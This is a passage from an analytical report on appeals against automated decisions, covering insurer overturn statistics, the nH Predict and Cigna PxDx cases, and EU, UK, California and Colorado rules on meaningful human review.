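| Marketplace, bills for care already given, 2024 | 19% | About 0.3% | About a third |

The 2025 Medicare Advantage figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers and leave out prescription drugs, so comparing them with the earlier figures doesn't show that appeals became less successful.

The 0.3% appeal rate is also low partly because many patients had nothing to appeal. Marketplace insurers refused about 85 million bills from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982. The refusals include bills that insurers later paid when hospitals sent new ones. Only 5% of the recorded reasons concerned whether the care was medically necessary, while 25% were administrative, such as duplicate bills or missing information.

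### What an overturn rate can't measure

The success rate of about 80% in Medicare Advantage appeals doesn't show that 80% of all refusals were wrong, because patients and doctors presumably appeal when they expect to win. KFF adds that the first request may have lacked a document that justified the treatment, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse at first and approve later.

Overturn rates also depend on what happens after a reviewer rejects an appeal. When a Medicare Advantage plan rejects one, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid or marketplace plans. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage plans a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. If so, their higher overturn rate partly reflects a better appeals process.

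Even if reviewers always decide appeals correctly, the figures put only very wide limits on how many refusals were wrong. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *o* the share of appeals that succeed. The share of all refusals that were wrong is at least *ao*, if all the unappealed refusals were correct, and at most 1 − *a*(1 − *o*), if all the unappealed refusals were wrong. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the range is 9% to 98%.

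Checking a random sample of decisions gives a much better estimate of the error rate than counting successful appeals. For a 2022 report, the inspector general had experts examine a sample of prior-authorisation refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers made in one week of June 2019. The experts found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed that year, about six times the error rate in the sample.

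The same figures suggest that appeals left many of the errors uncorrected. People appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, so appeals reversed only about 6% of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected an improper refusal, that is less than half of the 13%. This comparison is rough, because the sample covered only one week and some of the insurers, but it is more informative than the overturn rate alone.

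### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over AI and health insurance concerns these two rates. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into rehabilitation. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

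Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. The program, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and says staff who missed the target risked discipline.

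The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their refusals, and that about 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. News reports often call the 90% figure the tool's error rate, but it covers only the refusals that patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals give almost no evidence about the other 99,800 refusals, which could nearly all have been right or nearly all wrong. If the allegation is true, the 0.2% is the more troubling number, because a company that knew so few people would appeal would have little reason to avoid wrong refusals.

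UnitedHealth denies the central claim. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the company that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the program doesn't make coverage decisions and serves as a guide to what care a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

According to Becker's *UnitedHealth wants Medicare Advantage algorithm denials suit tossed*, the company also argued that the patients should have used the appeals process, since none of them had completed Medicare's appeals and some had never appealed. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the case continue because it considered finishing the process futile. It dismissed several other claims because federal law overrode them.

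The surviving legal claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the plaintiffs say a program decided them instead. They therefore have to prove who or what made the decisions, which an individual patient could hardly find out. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how its internal AI board oversaw it. The company did not have to provide the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the program.

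The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because the company could have tightened its policies at the same time. Refusal rates also vary widely between insurers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) describes a federal report on 19 Medicare Advantage organisations. They refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024, with rates ranging from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another.

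The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs object in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company raised this more than a year after the deadline. They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

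### Appeals to online platforms

Online platforms make far more automated decisions than insurers do, mostly about which posts to remove and which accounts to restrict. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. They can also go to an independent out-of-court body certified by a national regulator.

According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million (30%) of them. Platforms report billions of moderation decisions every year, so users challenge only a small share. Complaining usually takes a few clicks, so people with weak cases are probably more common among these users than among patients who appeal. That alone could lower the overturn rate, even if the platforms made just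 as many mistakes.

Far fewer people use the out-of-court bodies. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their rulings don't bind the platforms, so a platform can refuse to restore a post even when the user wins.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, reported that users won more than three-quarters of the cases it decided in its first year. That figure includes default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't provide the disputed content. Default decisions give platforms a reason to cooperate, but they aren't evidence that the platform's moderation was wrong.

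Being able to appeal may not make users feel better about the system. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several kinds of appeal in a 2020 online experiment about moderation on Facebook. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made users see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, users objected to the decision, the platform's inconsistency, its use of automation and the whole idea of moderating content. A reviewer who can only restore a post or leave it down cannot address most of these objections.

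This seems to conflict with the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which a right to contest made people rate the procedure as fairer. The results differ possibly because those participants read about a bank they had never dealt with, while Facebook users already had firm views about whether Facebook listens. The title of the 2020 paper quotes a participant as saying that "at the end of the day Facebook does what it wants".

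### Who appeals least

People can have good reasons not to challenge a decision they know is wrong. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of getting a $60 bill cancelled, and the appeal takes three hours. The appeal is worth $24 on average, or $8 an hour. A sensible person might pay the bill and stay angry, but the insurer's figures would be the same if the patient were satisfied.

Many people don't know that they can appeal. In KFF's 2023 survey of insured adults, only 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% weren't sure. The share who believed this was 58% among people with Medicare, 45% with Medicaid and 34% with marketplace plans. Only about 10% of people who had recently had trouble with their insurer had made a formal appeal.

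Appeal figures rarely include people's income, education or health, so it is hard to say precisely who doesn't appeal. Research on benefit applications gives some idea. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied the US government's closure of local Social Security offices, which made it harder to apply for disability benefits. Their 2019 paper found that the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, and that the closures mainly discouraged people with little education and low earnings. Appealing takes the same sort of effort, and people often have to do it when they have just lost money or care.

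Illness makes it harder to challenge a decision. A patient who must leave a nursing home on Friday has little time to gather medical records, and may need a relative or doctor to do it. *Contestability on the Margins* found through interviews that fear also keeps people from challenging decisions. A complaint can damage a tenant's relationship with a landlord, or a worker's with an employer, when the person depends on that relationship.

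For the same reasons, a low appeal rate is weak evidence that a system works well. An organisation could find out more by contacting a random sample of people who didn't appeal, checking their cases and asking why they let the decision stand. It could also send some refusals to a reviewer automatically, which would help people who would never have appealed.

### Appeals written by AI

AI tools can now do much of the work of appealing a health insurer's refusal. A patient uploads the refusal letter and some medical records, and the tool drafts a reply that cites the insurer's own rules and relevant research. Counterforce Health offers such a tool free to patients in the United States, and a company called Claimable charges about $40 for an appeal. General chatbots can draft similar letters.

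It is too early to see the effect in US insurance figures. People appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so the share had not risen by then. The 2025 figures can't show whether it rose that year, because insurers had to publish only the percentage of appeals that succeeded, not how many they received.

The signs are clearer at Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for unfair dismissals and other workplace disputes. It received about 31,500 cases in 2022–23 and about 44,000 in 2024–25, an increase of 40%. Its president, Adam Hatcher, named AI tools as a major cause and expected the total to pass 50,000 in 2025–26. New employment laws also gave the tribunal more work during those years, so AI can't explain the whole rise. Most of these cases challenge decisions by human employers, but the tools would make it just as easy to challenge an AI's decision.

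If appealing becomes easier, more wronged people will appeal, but so will more people whom the system refused correctly. In the earlier invented example, a system refused 40,000 applications, 2,000 of them wrongly. Among those who appealed, the reviewer reversed 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones. Suppose AI tools raise the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 40% to 80%, and the share of rightly refused people from 5% to 20%.

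| | Before AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 800 | 1,600 |
| Appeals by rightly refused people | 1,900 | 7,600 |
| All appeals | 2,700 | 9,200 |
| Errors corrected | 640 | 1,280 |
| Errors added | 190 | 760 |
| Overturn rate | 31% | 22% |
| Effect of review | 450 fewer errors | 520 fewer errors |

Twice as many wronged people win, but reviewers have more than three times as many cases and the total number of errors barely falls. The overturn rate also falls, which the organisation might wrongly take as proof that its decisions have improved or that most of the new appeals are frivolous. The outcome would be worse if the extra work made reviewers careless, and better if they asked for documents that a chatbot can't supply.

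A well-written letter also becomes a weaker sign of a strong case. Reviewers may have taken a careful argument as evidence that somebody had looked into the facts, but an AI tool can now write one in a minute, sometimes with invented citations. Such tools should help people who have good evidence but write badly, if reviewers look at the evidence, though they don't help patients who never learned that they could appeal.

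## What separates a genuine human review from a formality

A person can find the error and file a challenge on time but still fail because the reviewer approves whatever the system produced. The best-known example of this kind of approval comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna program called PxDx compared the test or procedure on each bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged pairs that weren't on the company's list. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches, mostly without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

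That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 refusals. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it denied nobody treatment because the patients had already received the care. The speed doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, since a doctor needs little time to refuse a test that a plan never covers for that diagnosis. But a doctor who hasn't opened the file can't notice that the diagnosis code is a typing error, or that the patient has a second illness that justified the test.

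Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not an AI system, to decide that care isn't medically necessary. Doctors had already signed Cigna's refusals, so requiring a qualified person to decide isn't enough unless the rules also cover how that person must reach the decision.

Cigna's doctors signed off on decisions before any patient had complained. If a reviewer signs at that stage without considering the case, the decision can fall outside laws that cover only automated decisions, and the person may then have no right to a review. When a review after a complaint is just a formality, the person loses their only chance to have the decision reconsidered. Laws now in force or about to start address these two problems differently.

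### Which decisions the laws cover

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, it wouldn't apply if an employee clicked "confirm" at the end. But European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that token involvement doesn't count, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse in almost every case. By the Court of Justice's reasoning, the score of 580 that left the loan officer no choice in Landau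 and Dempsey's example would be an automated decision, even though the officer signed the refusal.

An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud that its software had detected, and said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. It was sensible to make Uber prove the team's role, since drivers can't find out what the team did.

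The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. UK law now generally permits such decisions, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records, and relies on the safeguards in Article 22C to protect people afterwards. The European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. The proposal would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it, though people would keep the right to human intervention.

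California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a system falls outside the rules if a human knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A person who signed refusals at Cigna's speed would fail the requirement to analyse the information. The rules also leave out most small businesses, because they apply only to companies above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

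In certain fields, Colorado's law covers any decision that a system "materially influences", even if a human makes it. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps such as Uber, similarly covers decisions that automated systems make or support.

This difference matters when the human involvement is genuine. Suppose a careful manager reads a tenant's file, considers a rating based on someone else's debts, and ends the lease. In California, the manager's careful review would mean the rules didn't cover the decision, so the tenant would lose the right to appeal, while in Colorado the tenant could still ask for a review. Colorado's approach seems better for correcting errors, because a false rating can mislead even a conscientious person, but it will also produce more reviews.

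### What the person can demand

The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision before a human and the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained the second right in February 2025, in a case brought after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company.

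The court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, how it actually used their data to reach the result. It may help to say how different data would have changed the outcome, but handing over a formula isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person gets to see. The court linked the explanation to the right to contest, because people can't argue effectively against a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

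Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reopen the case. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this right. The Digital Omnibus proposed postponing most of the duties on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

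The Platform Work Directive is stricter. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation.

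California requires an opt-out or a human appeal, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for systems that an employer or school uses only to assess a candidate's ability to perform. The system must work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. Job applicants clearly valued a second look in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but under this exception they may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

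### Who has to do the reviewing

Neither Article 22 nor the UK's Article 22C describes the reviewer. Under the 2018 guidance on Article 22, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides. The Platform Work Directive requires the people who oversee automated systems to have the training and authority to overrule those systems, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so.

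| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest | Someone with authority and competence, according to guidance |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | Information, a say, human intervention and a chance to contest | A human, not described further |
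| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on certain high-risk systems | An explanation | Nobody |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated systems take or support them | Reasons, and a review with a reply within two weeks | The platform |
| California's rules | A system substantially replaces human judgment | An opt-out or an appeal, with exceptions | A human who can overturn the decision |
| Colorado's act | A system materially influences them | Data, corrections, and a review where commercially reasonable | A trained human who can override the decision and doesn't default to the system's output |

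None of these laws requires an organisation to show that its reviewers can tell wrong decisions from right ones. Green would want that evidence before anyone relied on the reviewers. Colorado comes closest to defining a genuine review, and the rules it drafted this year are the most detailed attempt so far.

### Colorado's new act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never applied it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced it, effective 1 January 2027. Some press coverage still used the old law's start date after the signing. On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported that readers would gain a right to appeal in 22 days.

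The new act is narrower. According to *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk, it drops the old law's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Colorado has therefore given up much of the system-wide checking that Green favours and now relies more on individual complaints.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version the Senate amended eight days before the signing, defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must not "default to the system output", and must know enough to understand the system's purpose, its weaknesses, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors that produced the result. The deployer has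 to offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado's bill also leaves out many decisions. It largely exempts health insurers because federal privacy law already covers them, so it would probably give patients no right to a review of refusals like Cigna's. It also excludes fraud-prevention technology, which might exempt accusations like those MiDAS generated in Michigan. The bill doesn't cover content moderation either, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means.

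A tenant who gets a sham review can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. A company gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the bill gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for enforcement, on the assumption that the work would need 0.4 of an extra employee. One part-time official can't check many reviews, so much will depend on whether companies comply voluntarily.

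There is some doubt about enforcement of Colorado's new act, but a company would be unwise to count on a suspension. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives the act's start date as 1 January, as does Zweifel-Keegan's article of 20 November. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the state had suspended enforcement after Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, but that lawsuit was over the 2024 law, which no longer exists.

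### The August draft of the review rule

The legislature left the details to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* says the review rule should clarify when a review is meaningful and when it is commercially reasonable. The department published a first draft on 11 August, revised it on 6 October and adopted final rules on 19 November. Rule 7.7 in the August draft explains the problem most fully, though parts of it may not be in the final rules.

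Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, the reviewer must, "whenever feasible", be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. The reviewer needs training in accurate and objective decision-making, in the information the system uses and in the subject of the decision. The more serious the harm, the more the reviewer must know about that subject. Senior managers must not steer the result, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review.

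The person must be able to explain why they want a review, say what information they dispute and send evidence. The company has 10 days to acknowledge the request and 45 days to complete the review. It then has to state its decision, the type of review, the factors it considered and its reasons. Those reasons must address the evidence in the case, not just repeat the system's general logic. The company also has to keep a record of who the reviewer was, what material they had, when they worked on the case and the reasons for their decision.

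Where possible, the company must suspend the adverse outcome until the review is over. Under the draft's other deadlines, a company has 30 days to tell a tenant why it won't renew the lease. If the tenant asks for a review 10 days later, the answer may not arrive until day 85. Without a suspension, a tenant whose lease ends on day 60 could win the review after someone else has moved into the flat.

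The draft lists seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable:

- the type of review the case needs
- the size of the harm
- whether anyone can reverse the harm
- how much the available evidence would add
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of one more review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

No single factor settles whether a review is reasonable, and the draft doesn't say how to weigh them. A landlord with 30 flats could rightly point to its small size, while the tenant could rightly point to the loss of a home. The draft therefore presumes that a review is reasonable if the adverse outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. In every case, the company has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable.

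A company can defeat the presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible, or that it couldn't change the outcome. The second ground is risky because the company has to predict the result of a review to avoid holding one. It should apply only where no evidence could matter, such as when a grant has a fixed income limit and the applicant agrees that their income is over it.

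### Two tenants and a store card

The draft applies the rule to three cases. The reviewer first works out what kind of review could change the result, then asks whether it is commercially reasonable.

In the first case, a property company's system rates a tenant as unlikely to pay, partly because of past breaches of the rental agreement. The tenant obtains the data and finds that it leaves out the result of an investigation that cleared them of some of those breaches. Running the system again would be pointless because it would still lack that fact, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence directly. Because the case concerns housing, the company must hold the review unless it can prove that a review is impossible or couldn't help.

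The second tenant's data are accurate and show no breaches or late payments. The tenant has no new evidence but thinks the rating is wrong. The reviewer understands how the system should behave and suspects a fault, so the useful review here is an audit of the system. If the audit finds a fault, the company corrects it and reruns the case. If the company can't correct it, the reviewer has to decide the case afresh on the tenant's evidence.

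In the third case, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the till and the system refuses. The reviewer confirms the refusal after checking that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the card's threshold. The reviewer doesn't have to look at any other evidence about the shopper.

| | First tenant | Second tenant | Card applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong, if anything | The data left out a fact | The rating doesn't fit the data | Nothing that the reviewer can find |
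| What the reviewer examines | The tenant's evidence | The system, and the evidence if nobody can repair it | The system |
| What is at stake | A home | A home | A store card |
| How it ends | A fresh look at the facts | A corrected decision if the audit finds a fault | The refusal stands |

The tenants get more partly because they have more to lose, but mainly because of what they can show. The first tenant has a fact that the system lacked, and the second has a result that makes no sense. In the draft, the card applicant has neither. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, both tenants contest the decision on epistemic grounds, while the card applicant can object only to the threshold.

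The store-card example is still worrying because the draft doesn't say whether anyone checked that the credit score was right. If the score reflected another person's default, the store's system would have "worked", and the reviewer could confirm the refusal without finding the mistake. Under the draft's general rule, a reviewer should look at the person's evidence when the system may have lacked important information. A card applicant who sends proof of mistaken identity should therefore get the same treatment as the first tenant. The example would then cover only people who send no evidence.

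The draft also doesn't say what happens in the second tenant's case if the audit finds no fault. A system can work as designed and still rate a reliable tenant badly, perhaps because it gives a lot of weight to something trivial. If the review ended there, as it does for the card applicant, a tenant with a spotless record would lose their home because of a design nobody had examined. In that case, the reviewer should at least have to decide whether the rating is believable.

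### What businesses object to

The US Chamber of Commerce criticized the draft in September. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, argued that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the department had added the draft's other requirements. Some of the objections are much stronger than others.

Crenshaw wants to remove the requirement of an independent reviewer because small businesses have few staff and some fields have few experts. The draft already allows for this by requiring one only "whenever feasible". Crenshaw also objects to protecting reviewers from retaliation, since the act doesn't mention such protection. But the act requires that reviewers have authority to override decisions, and a reviewer who would lose their job for using that authority doesn't really have it.

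The ban on automated help is the most expensive requirement for a large company, and Crenshaw points out that AI-assisted review is standard practice in insurance and finance. However, the ban may still allow some software, because the bill's definition of automated decision-making technology leaves out databases, calculators and tools that a person uses only to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. A reviewer would then be able to use software to translate an employer's letter, but not to ask whether to uphold the refusal. That seems a reasonable limit, because people often adopt a wrong suggestion once they have seen it. The ban also stops a company from letting a second AI hear the challenge, even if that AI would judge cases better than the staff do.

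Crenshaw makes a strong point about the clause saying that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reviewer who reversed everything without reading it would satisfy that clause, while one who studied a file for an hour and agreed with the system would get no credit. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, made a similar request in its *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), sent in July. It asked for the rules to state that a reviewer must exercise independent judgment but need not disagree with the system in any particular share of cases.

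Crenshaw's examples of suspending an outcome are a lender that has to put a refusal on hold and a landlord who has to delay ending a lease. The first hardly makes sense, because a lender can suspend a refusal only by lending the money. Suspension exists for cases like the second. Crenshaw also fears that people could keep a suspension going by sending one correction after another. Limiting repeat requests that contain nothing new would prevent that.

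Crenshaw also warns that detailed records would expose companies in later lawsuits. They may well, since the act leaves existing discrimination law in place. But without such records, neither a court nor the attorney general could tell whether a review had happened, as the Uber case shows.

CCIA is more concerned about volume. It argues that if routine matters such as shift changes trigger a right to review, reviewers will have less time for people with serious complaints. It opposes making companies redo the whole analysis in each case or offer unlimited fresh reviews of high-volume, low-stakes decisions. It also suggests considering whether the person has identified a specific factual error or merely disagrees with the result. That would be a sensible way to set priorities, but requiring a factual error before granting a review would exclude the second tenant, whose data contain none.

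The October draft moved the review rule to 8.7. Crenshaw still found it more prescriptive than the act, and asked for at least twelve months before the duties began. The attorney general's office had offered only a letter saying it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups made similar complaints at the end of October.

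### How a company could stay outside the rules

Consumer groups worry more about companies that never have to offer a review. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay sent joint comments titled *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026). The comments argue that a human "rubber stamp" shouldn't exempt a decision. They also argue that a company shouldn't be exempt because it uses a general chatbot instead of a scoring tool, if the chatbot produces a score.

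The groups want the person affected, not the company, to judge whether an outcome is adverse. This would stop a company from describing a smaller flat or a higher deposit as a success. Taken literally, though, the proposal would give a right of review to anyone who disliked their result, leading to the large number of requests that CCIA fears. The bill's own test is easier to apply. Under it, an outcome is adverse if the decision denies or materially reduces something or imposes materially worse terms.

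Their objection to the 60-day period is stronger. By the time the attorney general writes to a company that wrongly refused someone a flat, another tenant has probably moved in. A company that repairs its process within 60 days helps future applicants but not the person who complained. The groups conclude that the attorney general should rarely treat such violations as curable.

In late October, after the department revised the draft, EPIC called the rules a positive step but said many of them would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

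Much of this dispute is about how to show that a score influenced a human's decision. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumed such influence when the outcome matched the output, but a company could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information or that the company had consistently applied a fixed cut-off. Crenshaw wanted the state to go further and exclude simple threshold checks from the act, because they involve no discretion.

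That exclusion would be a mistake when the threshold applies to a score. Applying the 580 cut-off involves no judgment, but the applicant's score is an estimate that may be wrong. The applicant in that example needs a review more than most people because the loan officer can't help.

CCIA would instead test whether removing the output would leave the result unchanged in "the substantial majority of cases". This test could overlook many people whose result did depend on the output. Suppose an employer considers 1,000 applicants. With or without the system, it would reject 850 and interview 50, but it rejects the other 100 only because of their scores. The output makes no difference in 90% of cases, yet 100 people lose an interview. A better test would measure how many of the people the system scored badly would have succeeded without it. Here that is 100 of the 950 who were rejected.

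The final rules appear to keep a broad presumption of influence. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted Rule 6.2. It presumes that a system influenced a decision when the system produces a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision. Staney reads this to mean the state will assume a score mattered once a recruiter has seen it. To rebut this, an employer would need evidence that the recruiter considered other material, had enough time and was free to reject the score. In Staney's experience, few employers have written this down.

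If that reading is right, the rule would also cover a recruiter who saw the score and ignored it. That answers Crenshaw's complaint about penalising agreement, though probably not in the way the Chamber hoped. The burden on an honest employer is modest, since it only has to keep some notes or else offer a review.

### How to tell a genuine review from a formality

The share of decisions that reviewers reverse is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead in both directions. Suppose 5% of the refusals that reach a reviewer are wrong and a competent reviewer catches 80% of those. Each review has a 4% chance of correcting an error. A competent reviewer has a 44% chance of correcting none in 20 reviews (0.96²⁰), so a short run without a reversal is weak evidence that the reviews are a formality. The chance of correcting none in 200 reviews is about 0.03%, and an organisation with that record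 should suspect that nobody is reading the files.

If only one refusal in 1,000 is wrong, even a competent reviewer has about an 85% chance of reviewing 200 refusals without correcting any. An outsider usually doesn't know whether errors are that rare.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are exercising judgement by mixing 50 refusals it knows are wrong and 50 it knows are right into their ordinary work, without telling them which are which. A reviewer who reverses 40 of the wrong ones and 3 of the right ones is reviewing properly. One who reverses 5 of each can't tell them apart, and one who reverses none is treating the review as a formality. The test also addresses Crenshaw's point, because reviewers get credit for upholding sound decisions. The test cases have to include evidence from the person concerned, or they would test only how well reviewers second-guess a score.

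The other signs concern reviewers' working conditions and the answers people receive. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed with Colorado in October, calls for reasons specific to the decision and records of what reviewers considered. CCIA suggests asking whether a decision-maker can disregard the output without professional consequences. At naviHealth, staff allegedly risked discipline if patients' stays differed too much from the program's estimate.

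Some signs matter more than others. If the reviewer has no power to change the result, the review is a formality regardless of the other signs. The time a review takes is weaker evidence. A reviewer may need only two minutes to see that a payslip contradicts the file, though nobody can read a file in 1.2 seconds. A person who has challenged a decision can usually judge only the reply and how quickly it came, so a regulator or auditor has to check the rest.

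| Question | A genuine review | A formality |
|---|---|---|
| Could the reviewer have changed the result? | They can depart from the score and the cut-off when the evidence justifies it | The same score and cut-off bind them too |
| What did they look at? | The person's evidence and the original records | The system's output and the reasons it gave |
| What do they know about the system? | Its purpose, its main factors and its known weaknesses | Only the score |
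| How much time did they have? | Enough to read what the person sent | A quota that rules out reading it |
| Who are they? | Someone with no part in the first decision | The first decision-maker, or someone who reports to them |
| What happens if they disagree with the system? | Nothing | They miss a target or have to justify themselves, while those who agree don't |
| When do they see the system's answer? | After they have formed a view of the evidence, where possible | At the start, often with a draft reply |
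| Does the reply answer the person? | It deals with their evidence and explains why it did or didn't matter | It would fit anyone who complained |
| Does the answer come in time? | The organisation waits, or decides before the harm becomes permanent | The flat or the job has gone |
| Can they tell right decisions from wrong ones? | In tests, they reverse most of the known errors and few sound decisions | They reverse neither, or both equally often |

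## What challenges cost and who answers for the result

An organisation has to pay for independent reviewers who read the evidence and record their reasons. Somebody also has to answer for the decision if it is still wrong after their review. An organisation that faces no consequences for its mistakes has little reason to pay reviewers to find them.

### The price of a review

Little official data exists on what an appeal costs. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of the state's new rules at $4.8 billion over ten years, but that figure also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, with no separate figure for appeals. The estimated benefits of $282 billion come from reduced cybercrime, so they don't measure the value of appeals either. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a consultants' memo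 on a business lobby's website, argued that an earlier estimate of the costs was too low. The agency later simplified the rules for businesses. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), one change was to remove language from the risk assessments about evaluating the need for human involvement.

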